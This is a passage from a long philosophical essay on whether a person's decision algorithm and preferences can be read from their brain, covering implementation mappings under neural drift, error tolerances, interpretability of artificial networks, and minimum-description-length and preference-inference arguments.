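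An implementation mapping has to assign a state to every realizer, whichever side is right about the label, but the reasons behind the dispute affect how it can do so. If all the realizers of "wants tea" share a physical property, a theorist can define the state by that property; otherwise, the theorist can only list them. People who want to read values from brains therefore have reason to hope that the critics of multiple realization are largely right.

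### What happens to the mapping

Drift seems to require a mapping indexed to time, because a pattern of activity that realizes "wants tea" in March may realize something else in June. Write fₜ for the mapping that applies at time t. The agreement condition becomes

fₜ₊₁(T(b)) = A(fₜ(b)) for every brain state b and every time t.

Parallel routes require a disjunctive mapping, one that assigns "wants tea" if either route 1 or route 2 is in a suitable state. This works as long as the routes agree. If route 1 is in a tea state while route 2 is in a coffee state, the mapping assigns both "wants tea" and "wants coffee", so f is no longer a function. The theorist needs a further rule, such as following whichever route currently controls behavior. In the slug, that rule would select the direct route before the injury and usually the indirect one the next day.

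When a brain switches between strategies, the mapping must assign it a mixture of them. The simplest mixture for Ashwood's example mouse would be 69% engaged, 15% biased to one side and 16% biased to the other. These shares reproduce the mouse's average accuracy but not its long runs in one state. The theorist can account for the runs by adding a variable for the current strategy, which combines the three procedures into one larger algorithm. In that sense the brain still has a single algorithm, but the theorist must not add too many strategies, because an algorithm with a separate strategy for every trial would fit any sequence of choices. Testing the model on new trials, as Ashwood and colleagues did, guards against this, as does independent evidence of the switches. For example, *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that a mouse's arousal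 and spontaneous movements predict its performance state.

### When relabelling goes too far

If fₜ can change without limit, Putnam's problem returns in full. A system whose state never changes, so that T(b) = b, can then be mapped to an algorithm that alternates between Hungry and Sated. The mapping gives each state of the system one of the two labels and swaps the labels at every step. The new agreement condition then holds exactly for every state, including states the system is never in, so even a counterfactual test does not rule out the mapping.

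The same trick works for any system in which no two states lead to the same successor. The theorist can choose any algorithm without inputs and any starting mapping, then at each step give every state the label that the algorithm prescribes for its predecessor's label. The equation then holds because of how the theorist built the mapping, whatever else is true of the system. Inputs and outputs add constraints, but Chalmers's result about systems that record all their inputs suggests that many rival algorithms would remain.

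Disjunctions are less of a problem in themselves, since any mapping that groups several brain states is disjunctive, including harmless mappings. Putnam's grouping of the rock's states was objectionable because the states had nothing in common except the label he needed to give them.

The best protection is to let the mapping depend on physical facts about the brain instead of the date. Suppose neuron 1 fires on Monday when someone wants tea, and a strong synapse connects it to the cells that start the trip to the kettle. By Friday, neuron 2 fires instead and has the strong synapse. A theorist could write separate entries for Monday and Friday, or define "wants tea" as whatever activity the current synapses would pass on to the kettle cells. Only the second definition would still be correct if the role had moved to neuron 3. It also needs no time index, because Ku's complete model already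 includes the synapses in the state b. In the stopped system, no physical fact changes that could justify swapping the labels. If Haimerl and Machens are right that one readout can work across many days, the theorist may not even need to mention changes in the synapses.

Because this definition identifies a state partly by its effects, it would lead back towards the behaviorism of the minimal machine if only effects on behavior counted. Effects on other internal states must therefore count too, and the theorist must identify those states in the same way. The result is a network of definitions that must all fit the brain at once, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a fit with a list of dates.

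Stable structure in the activity of whole populations could limit relabelling further. Peters and colleagues found that drift was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the patterns of activity without altering the distances between them. If drift always has this form, the theorist may change the mapping only by a rotation or reflection, which rules out most arbitrary relabellings. Such drift also explains how behavior could stay the same. If r is a pattern of activity, w the weights that read it and R the transformation, then (Rw) · (Rr) = w · r, so the output doesn't change as long as the weights undergo the same transformation as the activity.

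But distances alone can't always determine the labels. Suppose two neurons have activity (1, 0) when someone wants tea, (0, 1) when they want coffee and (0, 0) when they want neither. If the neurons swap roles, the patterns for tea and coffee are swapped too, but every distance stays the same. A theorist who knew only the distances could still recognize "neither", which is nearer to the other two patterns than they are to each other, but could not tell tea from coffee. The mice in the figure-8 maze raise a similar problem, because the geometry of their cortical activity shared the maze's left-right symmetry.

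Following the drift in small steps would usually resolve this, since activity in neighboring sessions overlaps, but 18 turns of 10 degrees add up to a half-turn, which can exchange two opposite patterns without any sudden change. The new labels are correct if the synapses have changed to match the rotation, but if they have stayed the same, the state that the theorist calls "wants tea" now sends the person to the coffee pot. Peters and colleagues measured the arrangement of the patterns, and not the rule by which one pattern leads to the next, which is what the agreement condition concerns. A rule that stayed the same while the patterns rotated would constrain the mapping much more than stable distances do, but if the rule treated tea and coffee symmetrically, the theorist could tell them apart only by their connections to the senses and to action.

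## Approximate implementation and the choice of tolerance

None of these mappings will fit a real brain exactly, however carefully a theorist ties them to synapses or to the geometry of neural activity. The natural response is to accept a good fit in place of a perfect one. A brain approximately implements an algorithm if the mismatch between them is no larger than a stated tolerance, written ε. For a stochastic algorithm, the simplest condition is

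|Σ P(b, b′) − Q(f(b), S′)| ≤ ε for every brain state b and every algorithm state S′,

where the sum again runs over the brain states b′ that f maps to S′. Setting ε to zero turns this back into probabilistic implementation. Take the toy brain in which wanting tea ended with probability 0.1 from state a1 and 0.2 from state a2. No two-state algorithm with those groups fitted it exactly, but at ε = 0.05 it approximately implements one in which the want ends with probability 0.15.

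A tolerance also allows an algorithm to count some of a system's behavior as mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects, except that one particular pair of different objects puts it into the state it normally enters for matching objects, so it gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm, with an exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, but on that description the network has not misrepresented anything. They suggest that we might prefer the less accurate algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. This matters for Ku's procedure, which has to correct for a person's bad decisions. If someone who normally takes sugar in their tea absent-mindedly adds salt, an exact algorithm must contain a rule for adding salt in just those circumstances,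 while an approximate one can treat the salt as a slip.

### Measuring the mismatch

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the standard account of approximate fit, with the weather as its running example. A detailed model contains the wind speed and sea temperature at every point on a grid over the Pacific. A simple model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. To compare the models, we imagine changing the winds. We can run the detailed model and translate the resulting temperatures into the simple model's terms, or translate the wind change first and run the simple model. These are the two routes of the agreement condition, but we now measure how far apart the results are instead of asking whether they are equal.

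Each intervention on each set of background conditions gives one such distance, and someone has to combine them into a single number. The strictest way is to take the largest. In the notation used for brains, the condition is then

distance(f(T(b)), A(f(b))) ≤ ε for every brain state b that an allowed intervention can produce.

Beckers and colleagues also define average measures of error. One averages over background conditions but keeps the worst intervention. Another also averages over the different physical ways of carrying out the same intervention. They illustrate the reason for this second average with a thermostat. One could in principle bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody who talks about setting the temperature means that. Under a worst-case measure, this unusual arrangement alone can make the error large, whereas an average gives it almost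 no weight. A further option is to ignore small errors and measure the probability of a large one.

Whether a brain counts as implementing an algorithm can depend on whether we measure the average mismatch or the worst case. Suppose that 1,000 equally likely brain states count as wanting tea, and that 990 of them lead to making tea, as the algorithm specifies, while ten lead to pouring whisky. The average mismatch is 1% and the worst case is 100%. If the ten are firing patterns that an experimenter could impose but that would never occur naturally, the average is the better guide. If they are the states the person is in after terrible news, the average hides a regular pattern in the circumstances where it might matter most. An average also depends on how often each state occurs, so the same brain could stop meeting the tolerance if the person had a year with more bad news.

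Beckers and colleagues leave the measure of distance between two states open as "application-dependent". A model's errors about people's height may matter a great deal to one researcher and not at all to another. For decision algorithms, someone would have to decide whether confusing a desire for tea with a desire for coffee is a smaller error than confusing it with a desire for company, and neurons provide no scale for comparing the two. Researchers also differ over where to apply the tolerance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to the output, which is sensible for predicting behavior but reveals little about how well the algorithm's preferences match anything inside the system.

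Small mismatches also build up over many steps, as noise does. Suppose a want has a 0.02 probability of ending at each step, but the algorithm uses 0.01. After 69 steps, the want has a 25% chance of having survived, but the algorithm gives it 50%. A tolerance therefore means little unless it comes with the length of time over which the algorithm must stay accurate.

Correcting the algorithm's rules doesn't always remove the mismatch, because the fault can lie in the choice of variables. Beckers and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, and a simple model that combines X1 and X3 into one variable. The combined variable must then be both a cause and an effect of X2, and no set of rules without a loop can reproduce that. They also prove that if each variable in the simple model has its own separate set of detailed variables, the simple model is exactly true of some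 other system with the same parts and different rules. So an algorithm that only approximately fits someone's brain may exactly fit a different possible brain.

### How a tolerance loses the single answer

Exact lumping has a single coarsest version once the outputs are fixed, because merging two valid groupings always gives another valid one. This argument fails if states only need to match approximately, because closeness is not transitive. State 1 can be within ε of state 2, and state 2 within ε of state 3, without state 1 being within ε of state 3.

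Three brain states might lead the person to choose tea over coffee with probabilities 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62. Two states can be in the same group only if their probabilities differ by at most ε = 0.06.

| Grouping | Largest difference within a group | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | Yes |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 0.06 | Yes |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 0.06 | Yes |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 0.12 | No |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.12 | No |

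The two middle groupings have the same error and the same number of groups, and neither can be simplified further without merging all three states, which would exceed the tolerance. State 1 looks like indifference between the drinks and state 3 like a mild preference for tea. Whether state 2 counts as near-indifference or as a preference depends on which grouping the theorist picks.

The example limits the difference between brain states, whereas the condition at the start of this section limits the difference between each brain state and the algorithm. Under that condition, all three states could be grouped under one algorithm with a probability of 0.56. But the problem returns when there are more states. If two states with probabilities 0.68 and 0.74 are added, the theorist needs two groups, which can be either {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} or {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The largest error is 0.06 in both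 cases.

Computer scientists have run into the same difficulty when simplifying probabilistic systems. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of adding a tolerance to probabilistic bisimulation. Four define a relation of closeness between states without requiring it to be transitive. Each of these has one largest relation that includes all the others, but that relation doesn't sort the states into groups. The other four do sort states into groups, but combining all the valid groupings can produce an invalid one. Some of these four can even treat two systems as different when they are equivalent under exact bisimulation. An implementation mapping needs groups, so the unique largest relation from the first four definitions doesn't help.

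Exact ties like the one in the table will be rare in a real brain, and a theorist could break most of them by choosing the grouping with the smaller average error. Suppose we use the squared error and weight each state by how much time the person spends in it. State 2 then joins whichever neighbor is rarer, because that merger misdescribes the person for less of the time. This gives a unique answer, but one that depends on how often the neighboring states occur. A two-week holiday that made state 1 rarer than state 3 could change our description of state 2 from a preference for tea to near-indifference, even though state 2 itself had not changed.

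### Smallest sufficient circuits in a simulated fly

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the tolerance in a model of a real nervous system. Mahdavi and colleagues used a published simulator of the fruit fly's walking circuit, which has 4,604 neurons, including 144 motor neurons and one neuron that the experimenter stimulates to start the rhythm. Other researchers had already reduced the model to 148 neurons by keeping the motor neurons, the stimulated neuron and three interneurons, which are cells that connect other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues scored the motor rhythm from 0 to 1 and measured how much each reduced circuit's score dropped from the full model's. They certified a circuit if its average loss was reliably below the tolerance ε over 32 random parameter settings not used in the search, and if the rhythm seldom failed altogether.

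At ε = 0.05, the 148-neuron circuit passed easily, with an average loss of 0.017. Removing any one of the three interneurons raised the loss to 0.912, the same as removing all three. Replacing any of them with its counterpart on the other side of the body was just as bad. Larger circuits also passed, but this was the only minimum-size circuit the researchers found.

At ε = 0.10, it had at least two alternatives. One also has 148 neurons but replaces one of the three interneurons with neuron 86, and its average loss is 0.078. The other has 149 neurons, including a different group of four interneurons, and has an average loss of 0.090. There may be more at either tolerance, since there are nearly 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons from this model and nobody has tried them all.

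The choice between average and worst case mattered here too. In the worst of the 32 settings, the original 148-neuron circuit lost 0.332 of its score, so it would fail at ε = 0.05 if every setting had to pass. The only circuit the researchers tested that passes on both the average and the worst case is the original plus neuron 86, whose worst loss is 0.004. The results also depended on the task. The researchers ran another search for circuits that kept enough separate motor neurons oscillating, instead of a strong average rhythm. The best circuits they found for the two tasks had only three interneurons in common out of 11.

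These circuits are sets of simulated neurons, not algorithms, and the score measures only their motor output. Neuron 86 may do much the same job as the cell it replaces, in which case two of the three circuits could run the same algorithm. A single set of neurons could also implement several algorithms. The experiment does show that loosening a tolerance can turn one smallest solution into several, and that the smallest solution depends on how we average the errors. Someone has to compare the steps inside the circuits to find out whether loosening the tolerance also admits more algorithms.

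### Complete access to artificial networks

That comparison is much easier in an artificial neural network, where researchers can read and change every unit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that researchers have applied the same general framework to human brains, but they do not have this kind of access to any brain. Artificial networks therefore come closest to meeting Ku's assumption of complete physical knowledge.

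Researchers usually intervene on the network as they did in the task with two pairs of objects, replacing part of its activity with the activity produced by a different input. The score is the proportion of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. One minus this score is the average mismatch, so researchers in this field mostly use the average rather than the worst case.

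Méloux and colleagues show that many explanations of the same network can score perfectly. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed xor, the rule behind Ben's café visits. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly on their own. The units in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to align them perfectly with the network, including some for each algorithm. None of these explanations has any error on the test it passed, so a smaller ε would not rule any of them out.

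The totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because many explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The tests were also lenient in letting an explanation ignore whole sections of the network without showing that they were irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues think a stricter standard might help, but report that preferring the sparsest circuits did not single out one explanation.

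The effect of scale is harder to judge. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. But when one network was trained to compute several functions at once, the number fell as the functions increased from one to four. If both trends extend to brains, a brain's far larger size would raise the number, while its far wider range of tasks would lower it.

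Sutter and colleagues' theorem about arbitrarily complex mappings gives another reason why low error proves little. It applies when the network and the algorithm solve the same task and a few other conditions hold. The most important are that no layer of the network loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every possible output. Large language models seem to nearly meet both.

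They also trained such mappings in practice. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appeared. With flexible mappings, the algorithm scored 100% on language models with random connections, which couldn't do the task at all. With mappings restricted to rotations and reflections, it came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. As training went on, simpler and simpler mappings were enough. The complexity of the mapping, not the error, therefore reflected what the network had learned.

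Sutter and colleagues point out that the mapping in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It relies on perfect information about the network, and it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. This somewhat reassures a scientist with limited data, but it is much less reassuring for Ku, whose procedure starts from perfect information. The scores on random networks also came from examples held out of training, so testing on new cases didn't expose the problem there.

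A theorist must therefore choose both a tolerance, ε, and a class of allowed mappings. Geiger and colleagues include the second choice in their definition, under which a system implements an algorithm relative to a suitable class of translations. The two choices interact. One algorithm may fit a brain to within 5% under simple mappings, while a quite different one fits to within 1% under more complicated mappings, and we can't use ε to determine which of them the brain runs.

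### When many circuits share a mechanism

Explanations that look different can be the same explanation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence by copying the token (a word or part of a word) that had followed the same context earlier. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and repeatedly ran a program that searches for the connections a model needs for the task. The searches produced 75 sets of connections, called circuits.

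The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the evidence suggests that the models did not use separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The computation also still worked when internal activity was swapped between rare and common tokens. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program returns one of many interchangeable circuits each time it runs.

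A test that finds no difference may just be insensitive, so they also trained six small models to follow two different rules and confirmed, by damaging components directly, that the rules depended on different ones. Their method detected the difference in all six. In the main experiment, it could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and they did not test for differences between features within a single component.

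This result helps the case that a brain runs a single algorithm, because many different circuits can share one mechanism and so needn't be competing explanations. It doesn't show that the shared mechanism has only one correct description. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for single circuits, and showing that two circuits are interchangeable doesn't reduce the number of ways to interpret either of them.

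We also can't assume that circuits are usually interchangeable. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants*, trained 20 networks to switch among four rhythms. Some switches engaged different units. Others shifted the average activity of the whole network, or changed the timing between units so that one rhythm cancelled out and another emerged. The mechanism behind a given switch varied from network to network. These are differences between networks, like differences between people, whereas Makou and colleagues compared circuits within one model at a time. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers have to test each case, because they can't tell from the behavior or the wiring whether the mechanism is the same.

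### Can anything fix ε?

An upper limit is fairly easy to justify. A tolerance is too loose if an algorithm with nothing of interest inside it would pass. In one version of a model of the fly's nerve cord, Mahdavi and colleagues kept only the stimulated and motor neurons and lost just 0.051 of the response, so a model without the other 2,416 neurons would pass at ε = 0.10. In their model of the whole nervous system, the same reduction to inputs and outputs lost 0.746. An algorithm for a person should at least do much better than one that ignores everything between the senses and the muscles. This still leaves a wide range of tolerances, and there are three main ideas for choosing among them.

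**The brain's own noise.** The natural variation in neural activity can make a small mismatch hard to detect, but it doesn't show that the mismatch is too small to matter. Noise is why a state leads to tea with probability 0.56 instead of always or never, but it doesn't make the 0.56 itself vague. An observer would need about 540 choices for a good chance of telling 0.56 from 0.50, and about four times as many to tell 0.53 from 0.50. With enough data, any difference becomes detectable, so for someone with Ku's complete knowledge, a tolerance based on noise shrinks to zero.

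We could ask instead whether the difference is large enough to affect the person's life, given how noisy each choice is. On a single afternoon, the difference between 0.50 and 0.56 is almost unnoticeable. Over a year of afternoons, it comes to about 22 cups of tea. We can't determine from the noise which period to use. Even if the noise did give us a tolerance of exactly 0.06, the three states in the table would still allow two groupings, and we would have no way to choose between them.

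A tolerance can be chosen to suit its purpose. Engineers do this, and Beckers and colleagues expect scientists to do the same. The ideal gas law, for example, is accurate enough for some jobs and not for others. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar attitude to rival explanations, on which having several doesn't matter as long as each is useful for prediction and control. For reading values, the obvious requirement is that the remaining mismatch between algorithm and brain be too small to change which preferences we attribute to the person. A theorist could check this without knowing the person's values in advance, by listing the algorithms within ε of the brain, seeing whether they are value-equivalent, and reducing ε if they are not.

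This is the most promising of the three ideas, but the process may never produce agreement. Rivals that fit perfectly will survive any reduction in ε, and a small enough ε may leave only descriptions nearly as complicated as the brain. The idea also makes the attributed algorithm depend on what someone plans to do with it. An AI that orders lunch could work from a cruder algorithm than one that makes medical decisions, and for medical decisions, measuring the worst-case error would be safer than measuring the average. Critics like Schweizer, who think computational descriptions depend on human interests, would say this proves their point. A defender can reply that once the purpose is fixed, whether a brain meets the standard is a matter of fact.

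Geiger and colleagues' remark about correction suggests a standard that comes from the brain instead of the theorist. If the person who put salt in their tea grimaces, pours it away and starts again, their later behavior marks the salt as a mistake. We would then excuse mismatches because of their kind, not their size, so we wouldn't need a numerical tolerance. But people never notice many of their mistakes, and someone who pours away a cup of tea may simply have stopped wanting it. To tell whether they are correcting an error or have changed their mind, we already need to know something about what they want.

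**Stability across a range of tolerances.** An algorithm seems to be a feature of the brain, rather than an accident of the chosen ε, if it remains the best simple description over a wide range such as 0.02 to 0.40, and not only at 0.06. Suppose five states lead to tea with probabilities 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.60 and 0.61, and ε is the largest difference allowed within a group. For every tolerance from 0.02 up to just under 0.48, the only coarsest grouping puts the first three states in one group and the last two in the other. Being within ε of each other is transitive here because the states form two tight clusters with a wide gap between them. The evenly spaced states in the earlier table have no such gap, so they stay separate below 0.06, have two equally good groupings from 0.06 up to 0.12, and all merge from 0.12.

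Stability can therefore restore a single grouping if the brain's states fall into clusters. Whether the states behind people's preferences do so is an open question, and the fly models offer only a hint. In another version of the nerve-cord model, the smallest circuit that Mahdavi and colleagues found kept shrinking across the five tolerances they tried, with no stable range. In the model of the whole nervous system, the best set they found was the same 88,435 neurons at tolerances of 0.20 and 0.30. But their search deletes neurons in large blocks, which may be why the set did not change.

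The width of a stable range also depends on how we compare probabilities. A want that ends with probability 0.001 per step lasts 1,000 steps on average, and one that ends with probability 0.01 lasts 100. These probabilities differ by only 0.009, much less than the gap between the tea choices at 0.50 and 0.56, but the first want lasts ten times as long. If we compare ratios instead of differences, the two wants are far apart and the tea choices are close together, so a different algorithm may turn out to be the stable one.

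Makou and colleagues use another kind of stability, keeping only the connections that appear in most runs of the search program. This removes results that depend on a particular run, just as requiring a wide stable range removes results that depend on a particular tolerance. Neither method helps a theorist choose between two algorithms that both fit perfectly and appear every time. Where the brain's states have no clear gaps between them, every simplification adds some error, so the theorist needs a rule for how much error to accept in exchange for a simpler algorithm.

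## Choosing the algorithm that compresses the brain best

One such rule is to choose the algorithm that gives the shortest complete description of the data. A theorist writes down the algorithm, records every case in which the data depart from it, and counts the bits. This sum is the description length, and a description in these two parts is a two-part code:

total bits = bits for the algorithm + bits for its errors.

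Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits the principle behind this rule to Jorma Rissanen. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes it as the idea that the shortest description of the data gives the best explanation of them. The rule is attractive because nobody has to choose a tolerance in advance. A more complicated algorithm is worth its extra length only if it removes enough errors.

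### Two algorithms for one tea drinker

Suppose we have a record of someone's choices between tea and coffee. Algorithm D uses only the time of day. It takes 200 bits to state and gets 10% of the choices wrong. Algorithm R also uses the weather, the company and how the person slept. It takes 500 bits to state and gets 2% wrong.

An efficient code uses −log₂ q bits to record an event of probability q, so common events are cheap and rare ones expensive. With D, each correct prediction costs 0.15 bits and each error costs 3.32 bits. For an error rate e, the average cost per decision is

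H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

This comes to 0.469 bits for D and 0.141 bits for R. (The 200 and 500 bits include the cost of stating the error rates.)

| Decisions | Plain list of choices | Using D | Using R | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 341 | 542 | Plain list |
| 900 | 900 | 622 | 627 | D |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 669 | 641 | R |

D and R tie at about 916 decisions, and with fewer than about 377, neither is shorter than a plain list. This dependence on the number of decisions makes sense in a rule for inference, because more evidence can justify a more detailed hypothesis. It is odder in a definition of the algorithm a brain runs, since the person need not have changed between the 900th decision and the 1,000th.

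The result also depends on how we record the errors. If we marked each error's place in the list with a 10-bit number, 900 decisions would take 1,100 bits with D and 680 with R, so R would already give the shorter description. The efficient code is easier to defend, but the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* describes later codes that outperform two-part codes, including some that average over a model's possible settings. Averaging can compress the data better without selecting any one setting, so the best compression doesn't always identify a single algorithm.

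Another problem is that compression weights decisions by how often they occur, not by how much they matter. Encoding one more error under R takes about 5.6 bits. If the person once gives a kidney to a sibling, and R predicts that they won't, adding a rule about loyalty to the sibling shortens the description only if the rule takes fewer than 5.6 bits. It almost certainly takes more, so the shortest description omits the rule and records the donation as an error. An average tolerance has the same defect.

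### What exactly to compress

Ku describes the data to be compressed as the brain's transition function in the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, but as the brain's behavior in the abstract of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. In the comments on the latter, Ku adds that the procedure covers responses to all possible inputs.

The choice matters because small gains in accuracy add up over a long record. Suppose an algorithm takes a million more bits to describe than R but reduces the error rate from 2% to 1.9%. After about 177 million decisions, it saves more than a million bits on recording errors. No person chooses between tea and coffee that many times, but a transition function covers every possible state of a brain, and even the simulated block of rat cortex had vastly more than 177 million states. If every state or input counts equally,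 nearly all the data come from situations that no person will ever be in.

With that much data, the shortest description of a brain may well be a simulation of its neurons, with no beliefs or preferences in it. Ku avoids this result by considering only descriptions that have the form of a decision algorithm. Compression then picks the best decision algorithm for a brain, but it gives no independent evidence that the brain has one.

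We should also count the bits needed to state the implementation mapping. Otherwise a theorist can choose a tiny algorithm and put all the complexity in the mapping, as Putnam did with his rock. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed judging how real a pattern is by the length of the shortest program that translates the physical system into it. Counting the mapping's bits also helps when neurons drift, because a mapping that lists new labels for each date needs bits for every entry, while one that defines "wants tea" by the current synapses needs them only once.

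### How the choice of language matters

The length of an algorithm depends on the language in which we write it. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object x in a language L is called the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K_L(x). The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages L and M, there is a constant c such that

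|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in M that runs programs written in L. Putting the interpreter in front of a program in L turns it into a program in M and adds the same number of bits every time. An interpreter written in L does the same for programs in M, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

Suppose a new language adds 40 bits to R and leaves D unchanged. Over 1,000 decisions, R now takes 681 bits and D takes 669, so D compresses them better. The two now tie at about 1,038 decisions instead of 916. Even if the new language added 100,000 bits to R, R would compress better after about 306,000 decisions, because it saves a third of a bit on each decision and the extra bits are added only once.

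This reassurance does not apply when two algorithms make the same errors. The difference in their lengths then stays the same as data accumulate, so if it is small, a change of language can reverse it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that c can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which a favored answer is the single symbol 0 and all its rivals are extremely long. Such a language is obviously rigged, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

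Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no program can calculate it for every object, even with unlimited time. As far as Ku knows, it is the only uncomputable part of the proposal, and Ku suggests replacing it with a finite approximation. That may be good enough when one algorithm compresses the brain much better than the others, but different approximations could select different algorithms when the results are close.

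### Dennett's rival interpreters

A two-part code measures both complexity and noise in bits. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that people can reasonably trade them off in different ways, and that there may be no further fact about who is right.

Dennett begins with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program printed blocks of ten black dots followed by ten white ones, with some random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When the noise is light, a two-part code that states the pattern and then lists the exceptions is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Several patterns in the same data can pass this test.

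Suppose Jones sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise, while Brown finds a complicated pattern in that noise and is wrong 5% of the time. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot. If Jones is wrong 33% of the time, Brown's pattern gives the shorter description of 900 dots if stating it takes fewer than about 566 extra bits. Jones might not care, because a simple pattern is quicker to use and allows more bets. Dennett thinks the right trade-off depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can spare, and a count of bits measures neither.

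Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will take her own life and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat the missed prediction as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett allows that an interpretation can be wrong, for instance if its defender needs ever more far-fetched excuses. But two interpretations could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree in crucial cases.

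A realist will answer that more data must eventually distinguish them. This is true of D and R, because their error rates differ. Dennett replies that each interpreter may predict correctly in some of the cases where they disagree, with no pattern in those successes that either could use to improve.

The two-part code weakens that reply. Suppose the two interpretations take 250 bits each and are each wrong 5% of the time, but never on the same decision. Over 2,000 decisions, either one alone needs 823 bits. A description that combines them needs only 700: 500 for the interpretations and one for each of the 200 disagreements, to record which was right. The combined description becomes the shorter one after about 1,341 decisions. The same eventually happens whenever two equally accurate interpretations disagree, as long as they do better than guessing when they agree. With enough decisions,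 the stalemate between Brown and Jones therefore ends in favor of the combined description, which treats Ella as unpredictable in exactly the cases they were arguing about.

A realist could also appeal to a theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield that, among the patterns that predict a process as well as possible, the simplest is unique, apart from cases of probability zero. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions the theorem but declines to say what it implies for Dennett's view. The theorem doesn't cover the dispute between Jones and Brown, because they settle for less than the best possible prediction. Like the coarsest lumping, the simplest pattern also ignores any difference that doesn't affect predictions.

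Interventions give the realist a better argument. Dennett accepts that in the last moments before Ella acts, a close look at the details would favor Brown's interpretation. He replies that this means abandoning psychology for a lower level of description, and that both interpreters had agreed to treat those details as noise. Ku hasn't agreed to that. On Ku's account, an algorithm must match the brain's internal steps, so an experimenter could put Ella's brain into a state for which the two interpretations imply different next states, and see what happens next.

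In one of Dennett's footnotes, however, two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but they interpret it as running different programs and disagree about which of its outputs are errors. No experiment can settle their disagreement, and Dennett thinks the question of which program the machine really runs has no answer. Ku's procedure requires an answer, because it has to determine whether someone who put salt in their tea made a mistake.

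### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same problem arises for preferences, even if we know everything about someone's behavior. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, u, scores each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Given π, we want to find the pair for which p(u) = π.

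Any reward function at all will fit, because the planner might ignore it and produce π regardless. We might hope that simplicity would exclude such pairs. Take someone who drinks tea every afternoon and occasionally adds salt by accident:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Likes tea, dislikes salty tea | Usually chooses well, slips when distracted |
| Indifferent | Gives everything 0 | Follows the policy whatever the rewards |
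| Greedy | Gives 1 to whatever the person does, 0 to anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | Gives −1 to whatever the person does, 0 to anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | Dislikes tea, likes salty tea | Treats every reward as its negative |

All five pairs produce the same policy, so they make the same errors on any record, however long. We can only choose between them by length, and the reasonable pair can't be much shorter than the others. A short program can run the reasonable pair to get the policy, then build that policy into one of the trivial planners or reward functions. To make the reversed pair, a program only has to insert two minus signs. As long as the language can express these operations briefly, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the person likes tea or hates it.

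Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the indifferent and greedy ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about irrelevant high numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their case for this is less convincing, because the indifferent and greedy pairs have to contain the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy may be to state the reasonable preferences and planner that generate it. The reasonable pair would then be the shortest, but only by the few bits it takes to build the others from it, and a change of language could reverse the order.

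*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that two theories in physics are equally useful if they make identical predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions without being equally useful to an AI that will act on them. For example, making tea for someone who hates it is a serious mistake, even if we can predict perfectly that they will drink it.

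### What a causal model adds

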